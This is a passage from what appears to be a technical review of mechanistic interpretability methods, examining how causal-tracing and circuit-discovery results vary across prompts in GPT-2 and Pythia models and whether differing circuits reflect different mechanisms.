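The argument is weaker for the middle half of the IOI scores, because quartiles don't depend on how extreme the outliers are. GPT-2 small's average logit difference on this task is 3.56, so a range of 50 percentage points corresponds to about 1.8 logits on an average prompt. Dividing by each prompt's logit difference could still account for some of that range. A circuit that always falls short by 0.5 logits would score 75% on a prompt with a logit difference of 2 and 90% on a prompt with a difference of 5. The errors in logits for each prompt would show how much of the range is real, but Miller and colleagues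 report only percentages for this task.

They used a measure without such a denominator on another task, in which a small four-layer model completes the documentation of a Python function with the name of its next parameter. The measure was the probability of the correct name when only the published circuit was active, and it again varied widely from prompt to prompt.

In another example, Hase and colleagues used causal tracing to locate each of their 652 facts in GPT-J. Editing methods based on the average result target layers 4 to 9, but many facts had their largest tracing effect elsewhere, such as in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. They also divided by the total effect, but this is the same for every layer on a given prompt, so the division can't change which layer has the largest effect. However, if a fact has nearly equal effects in several layers, a small error could move its peak by many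 layers.

The differences between templates that Wu and colleagues found also remain, because they appear in the circuits' edges and not only in their scores. A total effect could also be near zero because two strong mechanisms push the output in opposite directions and almost cancel. A circuit that included only one of them would have a large error in logits as well as a large ratio, so researchers should check the unnormalised error before dismissing an outlier.

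### What papers usually show

*PatchLens* (2026) describes the usual way to present patching results, a line plot of the patched run's output against the patched layer. Heatmaps of layers against positions or heads are also common. Both formats usually show means over prompts.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They selected 1,000 factual prompts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and added noise to the subject's name. This reduced the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to about 8.5%. They then restored the model's internal state at one layer and one position at a time. Restoring states in the last layers at the end of the prompt had strong effects, as expected just before the prediction. The main discovery was another peak in the middle layers at the subject's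 last token, where the average indirect effect reached 8.7 percentage points at layer 15.

Meng and colleagues presented the average effects as heatmaps and, in an appendix, as line plots with 95% confidence intervals. The intervals showed that the peaks were not due to sampling error. But they measure uncertainty about the mean, not how much the effects vary across prompts.

Two other results in the appendix give a better idea of the variation. When Meng and colleagues restored ten neighbouring MLP layers at the place that worked best on average, the mean probability of the right answer rose to 15.0%, about 6.5 points above the corrupted run. When they chose the best place separately for each prompt, it rose to 23.6%, a gain of about 15 points. Choosing separately can never give a lower average, and it also exploits any random error. Still, the size of the difference suggests that the peak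 of the average heatmap is often not the best place for a particular prompt.

The appendix also shows single prompts that break the pattern. For "Mitsubishi Electric", the decisive word was "Mitsubishi" rather than the last word of the name, and for "Madame de Montesson" it was "Madame". For another prompt, no part of the subject's name had a strong effect. The paper does not report how many of the 1,000 prompts are exceptions like these. A histogram of the layer and token with the largest effect on each prompt would show this without new experiments.

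### Looking for the worst prompts

An average also gives little indication of how badly a circuit can fail. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for the prompts on which three published circuits, for IOI, Greater-Than and the Python documentation task, differed most from the full model. For each task, they combined 1,000 base prompts with 1,000 counterfactual prompts to make a million pairs. They measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the full model's output and the circuit's, which involves no division by a total effect.

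| Task | Mean divergence | Standard deviation | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 1.70 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 1.45 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-Than | 2.09 | 1.04 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The worst IOI pair had the base prompt "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The full model's most likely continuation was "Tiffany", but the circuit's was "them". The same error occurred in eight of the ten worst pairs. On Greater-Than, the circuit's top prediction matched the model's in all ten of the worst cases. Those cases were the worst because the base prompt had a late year such as 1694, which leaves few correct answers, while the counterfactual prompt had a year ending in 01, which allows almost any.

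A difference between the circuit's most likely word and the full model's is clearer evidence of failure than the size of the divergence. On one of the ten worst IOI pairs, the most likely word was "Allison" for both, yet the divergence was 13.5. The divergence for a single next word could hardly be that large when both put the same word first, so the measure may include predictions at other positions in the sentence.

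The choice of counterfactual prompts probably also made the failures worse. The two prompts in a pair could differ in place and object as well as in names, whereas in the original IOI data they differ only in names, so the components outside the circuit received values from a less similar sentence. On the Python task, seven of the ten worst pairs used the same counterfactual prompt, which had a parameter called "file", and the circuit often predicted "file" even though the base prompt did not contain it.

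Worst cases can also suggest what a circuit is missing. Six of the ten worst IOI pairs involved a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that romantic objects activate parts of the network outside the circuit. But four of those six pairs used the same base prompt. Across the ten pairs, the right answer was usually a woman's name and the names in the counterfactual prompt were usually men's, so gender could also be the cause. To find out, a researcher would have to vary the object and the names separately.

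A maximum is hard to compare between studies because it tends to rise with the number of prompts. High percentiles are more stable, and a few dozen to a few hundred prompts are enough to bound them. If we draw 59 independent prompts, the probability that all of their values fall below the true 95th percentile is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. The largest of the 59 values is therefore at or above the 95th percentile with a probability of about 95%. For the 99th percentile, we need 299 prompts.

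These bounds can be loose, and tighter bounds need more data. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that with 1,282 independent prompts, the sample's 96th percentile is an upper bound for the true 95th percentile with 95% probability. Their million pairs reuse the same 2,000 prompts, so they suggest treating the pairs as 1,000 independent samples. Prompts that share a template provide even less information.

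### A table that shows the variation

Most of this information fits into a small table. The example below uses the imaginary head 1, whose average effect is 1.0 on ABBA sentences and 0.2 on BABA sentences, and adds some variation within each name order. Each effect is the reduction in the logit difference when we patch the head, so a negative value means patching makes the model favor the right answer more.

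| | ABBA | BABA | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of prompts | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Mean total effect | 3.4 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Mean indirect effect | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Standard deviation | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 5th to 95th percentile | 0.2 to 1.8 | −0.5 to 0.9 | −0.3 to 1.6 |
| Prompts with reversed sign | 2% | 31% | 17% |
| Most negative effect | −0.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Ratio of means | 29% | 6% | 17% |

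A typical line plot would show only the overall mean of 0.6, perhaps with a confidence interval from 0.56 to 0.64. The table also shows that the head matters mainly on ABBA sentences and works against the right answer on nearly a third of BABA sentences. The total effects are similar for both orders, so a difference in the denominator can't explain the gap between 29% and 6%.

With many templates, a plot with one row per template would serve the same purpose. The effects with reversed signs may include many that are practically zero, so it helps to count only those beyond a stated size, such as 0.1 logits. Authors who exclude prompts with small or negative total effects should also report how many they excluded and the average before exclusion.

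Some differences between groups will be due to the choice of test prompts. Rai and colleagues estimated that the noise floors for their transfer tests were between 1.3 and 3.1 percentage points for arithmetic in Llama, but as high as 21.9 points for entity binding in Qwen. A 10-point difference between two groups could therefore be clear evidence on one task but within the noise on another.

The interaction between components is also worth reporting. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that a component's natural indirect effect includes a part that depends on the state of other components. The paper recommends measuring this part, because its size and sign can indicate that a conclusion depends on the prompt, or that ranking components one at a time will miss some of the mechanism.

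Whether neurons interact also depends on the scale. In Vig and colleagues' experiment on professions, the separate effects of all the neurons in GPT-2 small added up to 4.0, but patching them all together had an effect of 112. They interpreted this as neurons reinforcing one another. But suppose two neurons each triple the pronoun ratio, whatever the other does. Their separate effects are 2 and 2, but their joint effect is 8, because the ratio becomes nine times as large. Measured in logits, the two effects add up, so there is no interaction.

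## Whether different circuits mean different mechanisms

A circuit search can return different subgraphs for the same computation, so finding different circuits for two sets of prompts does not show that the model handles them in different ways. Suppose that either of two edges, A and B, is enough to carry some piece of information, and that a method removes edges one at a time. If it tests A first, the output hardly changes, so it deletes A. B is now essential, so the method keeps it. If the method had started with B, it would have deleted B and kept A, even though the network's computation is the same.

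Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, looked for this problem in real language models. Their results are the most serious challenge to inferring many mechanisms from many circuits.

### 75 circuits for one copying task

The task is to copy a word. Each prompt contains five unrelated words, a target word, ten more unrelated words, and then the first five words again. The model should continue with the target. The rule is the same whatever the words are, so Bayat Makou and colleagues varied only how common the words were in the Pythia models' training text. They made four frequency bands of 703 words each, matched for length, and a control condition that drew words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency.

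They studied five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. For each model and condition, they drew new words and prompts three times and found a circuit each time, for a total of 75. Their method, ACDC, goes through the network's edges one at a time. It replaces each edge's value with its value from a corrupted prompt, in which random words replace the repeated ones, and permanently deletes the edge if the output changes by less than a fixed threshold.

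In Pythia-1.4B, the average overlap was 0.366 between circuits from different frequency bands and 0.385 between circuits from the same band. In all five models, overlap was 0.01 to 0.03 higher within bands than between them. Word frequency does affect which edges ACDC keeps, but most of the difference between two circuits remains when the frequency is the same. The low overlap between bands is therefore weak evidence that the model copies rare and common words differently.

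### Do the differences matter?

Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested each circuit on the other conditions. In Pythia-1.4B, the circuits averaged 88% accuracy on their own condition and 86% on the others. The gap was only 2 or 3 percentage points in every model.

They also sorted the edges by how many of the five conditions each appeared in. The edges common to all five conditions, used alone, reached 71% of the full circuits' accuracy in the smallest model and only 14% in the largest. Adding the edges found in three or four conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70 million parameters. Edges found in only one condition therefore contributed almost nothing. They were also unstable, since about nine in ten appeared in only one of the three extractions.

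Bayat Makou and colleagues also report that these band-specific edges help other bands 81% to 97% as much as their own. This is weaker evidence than it seems. In every model, the reported gain from adding the edges equals the entire difference between the all-condition core and the full circuit. The test therefore seems to have added everything outside the core, including edges that three or four conditions share, which would be expected to help other bands.

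Next, the team copied the residual stream at the last word of one prompt into a run on another and checked whether the model then gave the first prompt's target. The four larger models did so at least 94% of the time for every pair of bands. The success rates for copying between bands and within a band differed by at most 0.4 percentage points.

However, they made these swaps at whichever layer worked best, which was layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410M and layer 21 of 24 in Pythia-1.4B. By those layers, the state probably already contains the answer. The result shows that the model represents rare and common answers in the same format, but not that it computes them in the same way.

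The one clear effect of frequency was on timing. When the researchers read off a prediction at every layer, the predictions settled on rare words later than on common ones, by about 29% of the network's depth in Pythia-1.4B. The researchers could not explain this delay, so "one mechanism" here has to allow for a difference in timing.

### Could the tests have found two mechanisms?

A test that finds no difference is informative only if it can detect one that exists. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of each prompt determines which rule applies. Under one rule, the model has to find an earlier occurrence of the last token and copy the token that followed it. Under the other, it has to ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a table memorised in training.

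Seven of the models learned both rules. Before looking for circuits, the team checked that the rules used different parts of the network. In one model, ablating the attention heads in the last three of its four layers reduced accuracy on the copying rule from 100% to 0% and left the memorised rule intact. Ablating the MLPs in those layers reduced accuracy on the memorised rule to 20% and hardly affected copying. Six models passed this check.

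The same procedure that had found no difference between frequency bands easily separated the two rules in all six. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 on average, while circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.21, not far above the 0.14 expected from their sizes alone. The edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

This was an easy case, because one rule depended on attention and the other on MLPs. The seventh model failed the check because its memorised rule also used attention, and the researchers left it out. Large pretrained models may well have routes that overlap in this way, and the control doesn't show whether the tests would tell them apart.

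The tests could also miss small differences. Bayat Makou and colleagues estimate that, depending on the model, they had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points for circuits on their own band. This estimate treats the 15 comparisons for each model as independent, although they come from only three sets of prompts.

They detected an advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points in all five models. They attribute it to the corrupted prompts, because it disappeared when they set the removed edges to zero and was no longer statistically significant when they used average values instead. Neither check is convincing in the three largest models. Setting the edges to zero reduced their accuracy to almost nothing, which left no advantage to measure. With average values, the advantage grew to about 5 to 7 points but was too uncertain to be significant. A small real difference between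 the bands therefore remains possible.

### Whole components or single edges

How well a circuit scores also depends on which edges the researcher leaves intact during evaluation. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the edges that the method selected. Source-level evaluation keeps every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one selected edge. Most circuit studies use source-level evaluation, which is more lenient.

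In Pythia-1.4B, the edges shared by all five conditions had an accuracy of about 12% at edge level and 97% at source level, a gap of 85 points. The gap was smaller in the other models, down to 22 points in Pythia-70M. These figures are for the shared edges, not complete circuits, but they show how source-level evaluation can make a circuit look complete when it lacks most of the connections it needs. Source-level evaluation also makes transfer tests too easy, because two circuits that connect the same heads in different ways become almost the same circuit once every outgoing connection is restored.

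Edge-level evaluation can still miss some differences between mechanisms. ACDC keeps or deletes an edge at all token positions at once, so the tests wouldn't reveal whether two bands use the same edge at different positions. A rough check with gradients found a small difference of this kind between bands, slightly larger than the difference between repeated extractions from one band. The tests also can't detect whether a head sends different features along the same edge. ACC++ found a difference at this feature level in GPT-2 small, where head (9,9) receives different signals on ABBA and BABA prompts.

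### Many circuits that work

A search might return several circuits for at least three reasons. The method may be noisy, there may be many equally good subsets of one redundant computation, or the network may contain several independent routes to the answer. Bayat Makou and colleagues argue that they have direct evidence for the first two and that their results are compatible with the third but don't establish it.

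*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) studies networks that compute simple logical functions and are small enough for researchers to list every candidate explanation. Many different circuits reproduced the networks' behaviour, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for subgraphs that could perform the IOI task with every other edge set to zero, and penalised the search for reusing edges it had already found. Two of the resulting subgraphs had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, with only 96 in common, an overlap of 0.041. Both ranked the right name above the wrong one on every test prompt.

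Bayat Makou and colleagues see one mechanism behind many circuits, whereas Chen and colleagues see several mechanisms that coexist when the model runs normally. But the experiment by Chen and colleagues shows only that each subgraph can do the task on its own, not that the intact network uses both.

Another of their results makes the two subgraphs look less independent. When they removed the first subgraph, accuracy fell to 46%, about chance, even though the remaining network still contained 1,193 of the second subgraph's 1,289 edges. The second subgraph therefore can't simply replace the first. Either it depends on the 96 shared edges, or it stops working when the edges around it are active.

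### A circuit that fails on another prompt

In the opposite case, two circuits differ and one fails on the other's prompt. In the pair of agreement prompts from Wu and colleagues, for example, the circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" favoured the wrong verb form by 22 percentage points on "The teachers the parent".

Wu and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the circuit pushes the model toward the wrong verb form, but the circuit may simply have no effect. In their test, every edge outside the circuit carries its value from the corrupted prompt, "The teachers the parents", which calls for the opposite verb form. A circuit that did nothing would therefore get the corrupted prompt's score, which is probably negative but which Wu and colleagues do not report. The borrowed circuit recovered nothing if that score was −22 points, and made matters worse if it was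 −10.

In either case, the borrowed circuit failed on a prompt where the prompt's own circuit favoured the right form by 7 points. This may be because the verb must agree with "senators", several words back, in the first sentence, and with "parent", the word just before it, in the second. But then we might expect transfer to fail in the other direction too, whereas the second prompt's circuit worked fairly well on the first. We can't tell from one pair of prompts how common such failures are, or what causes them.

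### What each test can show

Five kinds of evidence bear on whether two circuits reflect different mechanisms.

| Test | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Edge overlap | Whether two circuits contain the same connections | Whether other connections could do the same work |
| Repeated extraction | How much circuits differ when the prompts are the same or of the same kind | Whether a larger difference between kinds of prompt affects the computation |
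| Transfer | Whether one circuit can do another's job | Whether it does the job in the same way |
| Swapping internal states | Whether later layers can use a state from another prompt | How earlier layers produced that state |
| Comparing incoming signals | Whether a component receives the same information on both prompts | Whether the difference changes the answer |

A low overlap between the circuits for two templates means little until we know how much two circuits extracted from the same template overlap. In a smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement, Bayat Makou and colleagues reran ACDC on the same prompts with the same random seed, and the circuit for Pythia-1.4B went from 405 edges to 429. Using new prompts of the same kind adds more variation, as the bootstrap experiments on averaged circuits also showed.

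A successful transfer is easier to misread than a failed one. A large circuit may transfer because it contains two mechanisms, like the circuit Rai and colleagues found on a mixture of sums and box prompts. But a failure may mean only that the search missed an edge required for the second set of prompts. Failure in both directions is better evidence that the mechanisms differ, especially if the circuits are the same size and each works well on new prompts of the kind used to find it.

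Comparing signals can reveal a difference that transfer would miss, because the same edge may carry different information on different prompts. To find out whether the difference matters, a researcher has to exchange the signals and see whether the component still performs the same function. For head (9,9), this would mean giving it the ABBA signal on a BABA prompt and checking whether it still attends to the right name.

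### The level of description

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as one mechanism. GPT-2 small seems to have a single method for indirect object identification (IOI) at the level of heads, because head (9,9) copies the name on every prompt. It seems to have two at the level of signals, one for each name order. Bayat Makou and colleagues mention this case as the reverse of their own, since the components are the same but carry different information.

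*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) formalises the idea that different circuits implement the same interpretation if they correspond to the same higher-level algorithm. But researchers still have to choose how detailed that algorithm should be. For example, "output the name that occurs only once" covers both name orders, while "output the second name in the pair" covers only one. Li and Subramani faced a similar trade-off between whole heads and single neurons.

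Whether to count one mechanism or two can depend on the purpose of the explanation. A developer who plans to delete head (9,9) can treat its role in ABBA and BABA prompts as one mechanism, because the deletion affects both. If she plans to remove only the signal that the head relies on in BABA prompts, she needs to distinguish two mechanisms, because the change would probably harm performance on those prompts and leave performance on ABBA prompts mostly unaffected.

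### Word frequency, word order and templates

The findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest, because the papers vary their prompts in different ways. Replacing common words with rare ones changes neither the copying rule nor the answer's position. However, swapping the names in an IOI sentence changes the answer's position, and a new agreement template can change which noun the verb must match.

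Bayat Makou and colleagues also chose a task for which the model seems to have only one method. When they moved the target word in front of the five repeated words, Pythia-160M never gave the right answer. In 94% of cases it gave the word after the five, as its usual copying rule would predict. Their experiment shows that circuits can differ when the mechanism does not, but it can't show how often this happens in tasks that the model might solve in several ways. They say they don't regard all differences between circuits as illusory.

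The closest comparison is between two studies of subject-verb agreement in Pythia-160M. Bayat Makou and colleagues used one sentence form and varied the frequency of the nouns. Circuits from different frequency bands overlapped almost as much as circuits from the same band (0.69 versus 0.71), and they transferred almost perfectly across bands. Wu and colleagues varied the template and found that the circuits depended on it. These results fit the idea that templates matter and word frequency doesn't. But the methods may account for part of the contrast, because Wu and colleagues used gradients to build a circuit for each prompt, whereas Bayat Makou and colleagues ran ACDC on many prompts at once.

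The papers also score transfer differently. Bayat Makou and colleagues shortened the copying prompts by removing the ten words in the middle and reported a transfer of 96.7% between the short and standard versions. This figure averages over both directions:

| Circuit found on | Accuracy on short prompts | Accuracy on standard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Short prompts | 82.7% | 80.4% |
| Standard prompts | 88.9% | 92.4% |

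The standard circuit does better than the short-prompt circuit on both kinds of prompt, by 12 points on standard prompts and by 6 points on short ones. Rai and colleagues score transfer in each direction separately and would probably have called this a one-way transfer.

The word-frequency bands in Pythia-1.4B show the same pattern. Circuits from the two bands with the most common words reached 71.7% on the two rarer bands, whose own circuits averaged 82.9%. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to circuit size, since the circuits for rarer words are larger and contain most of the edges in the others. Size can't explain the one-way transfers among Rai and colleagues' 136 pairs of task variants, because every circuit there had 5% of the model's edges. The scoring rule doesn't explain the seven pairs whose circuits failed to transfer in both directions, and these pairs remain the best evidence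 that some variants of a task use different mechanisms.

An experiment that varied both template and word frequency could show whether templates differ in kind. Agreement in Pythia-160M would be a good task because results already exist for both variables. A researcher would take two templates whose circuits barely overlap and fill each with rare nouns and then with common nouns, making four sets of prompts. She would extract at least five circuits of the same size from each set, with separate edges for each token position, and test every circuit on all four sets.

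If changing the template only changes which of several equivalent edges the method keeps, each template's circuits should work as well on the other template as on new prompts from their own. If the templates use different mechanisms, the circuits should transfer between rare and common nouns but not from either template to the other. She could then ablate, in the full model, the components that only one template's circuits use. If the mechanisms are separate, this should damage agreement in that template but not in the other, whichever template she chooses.
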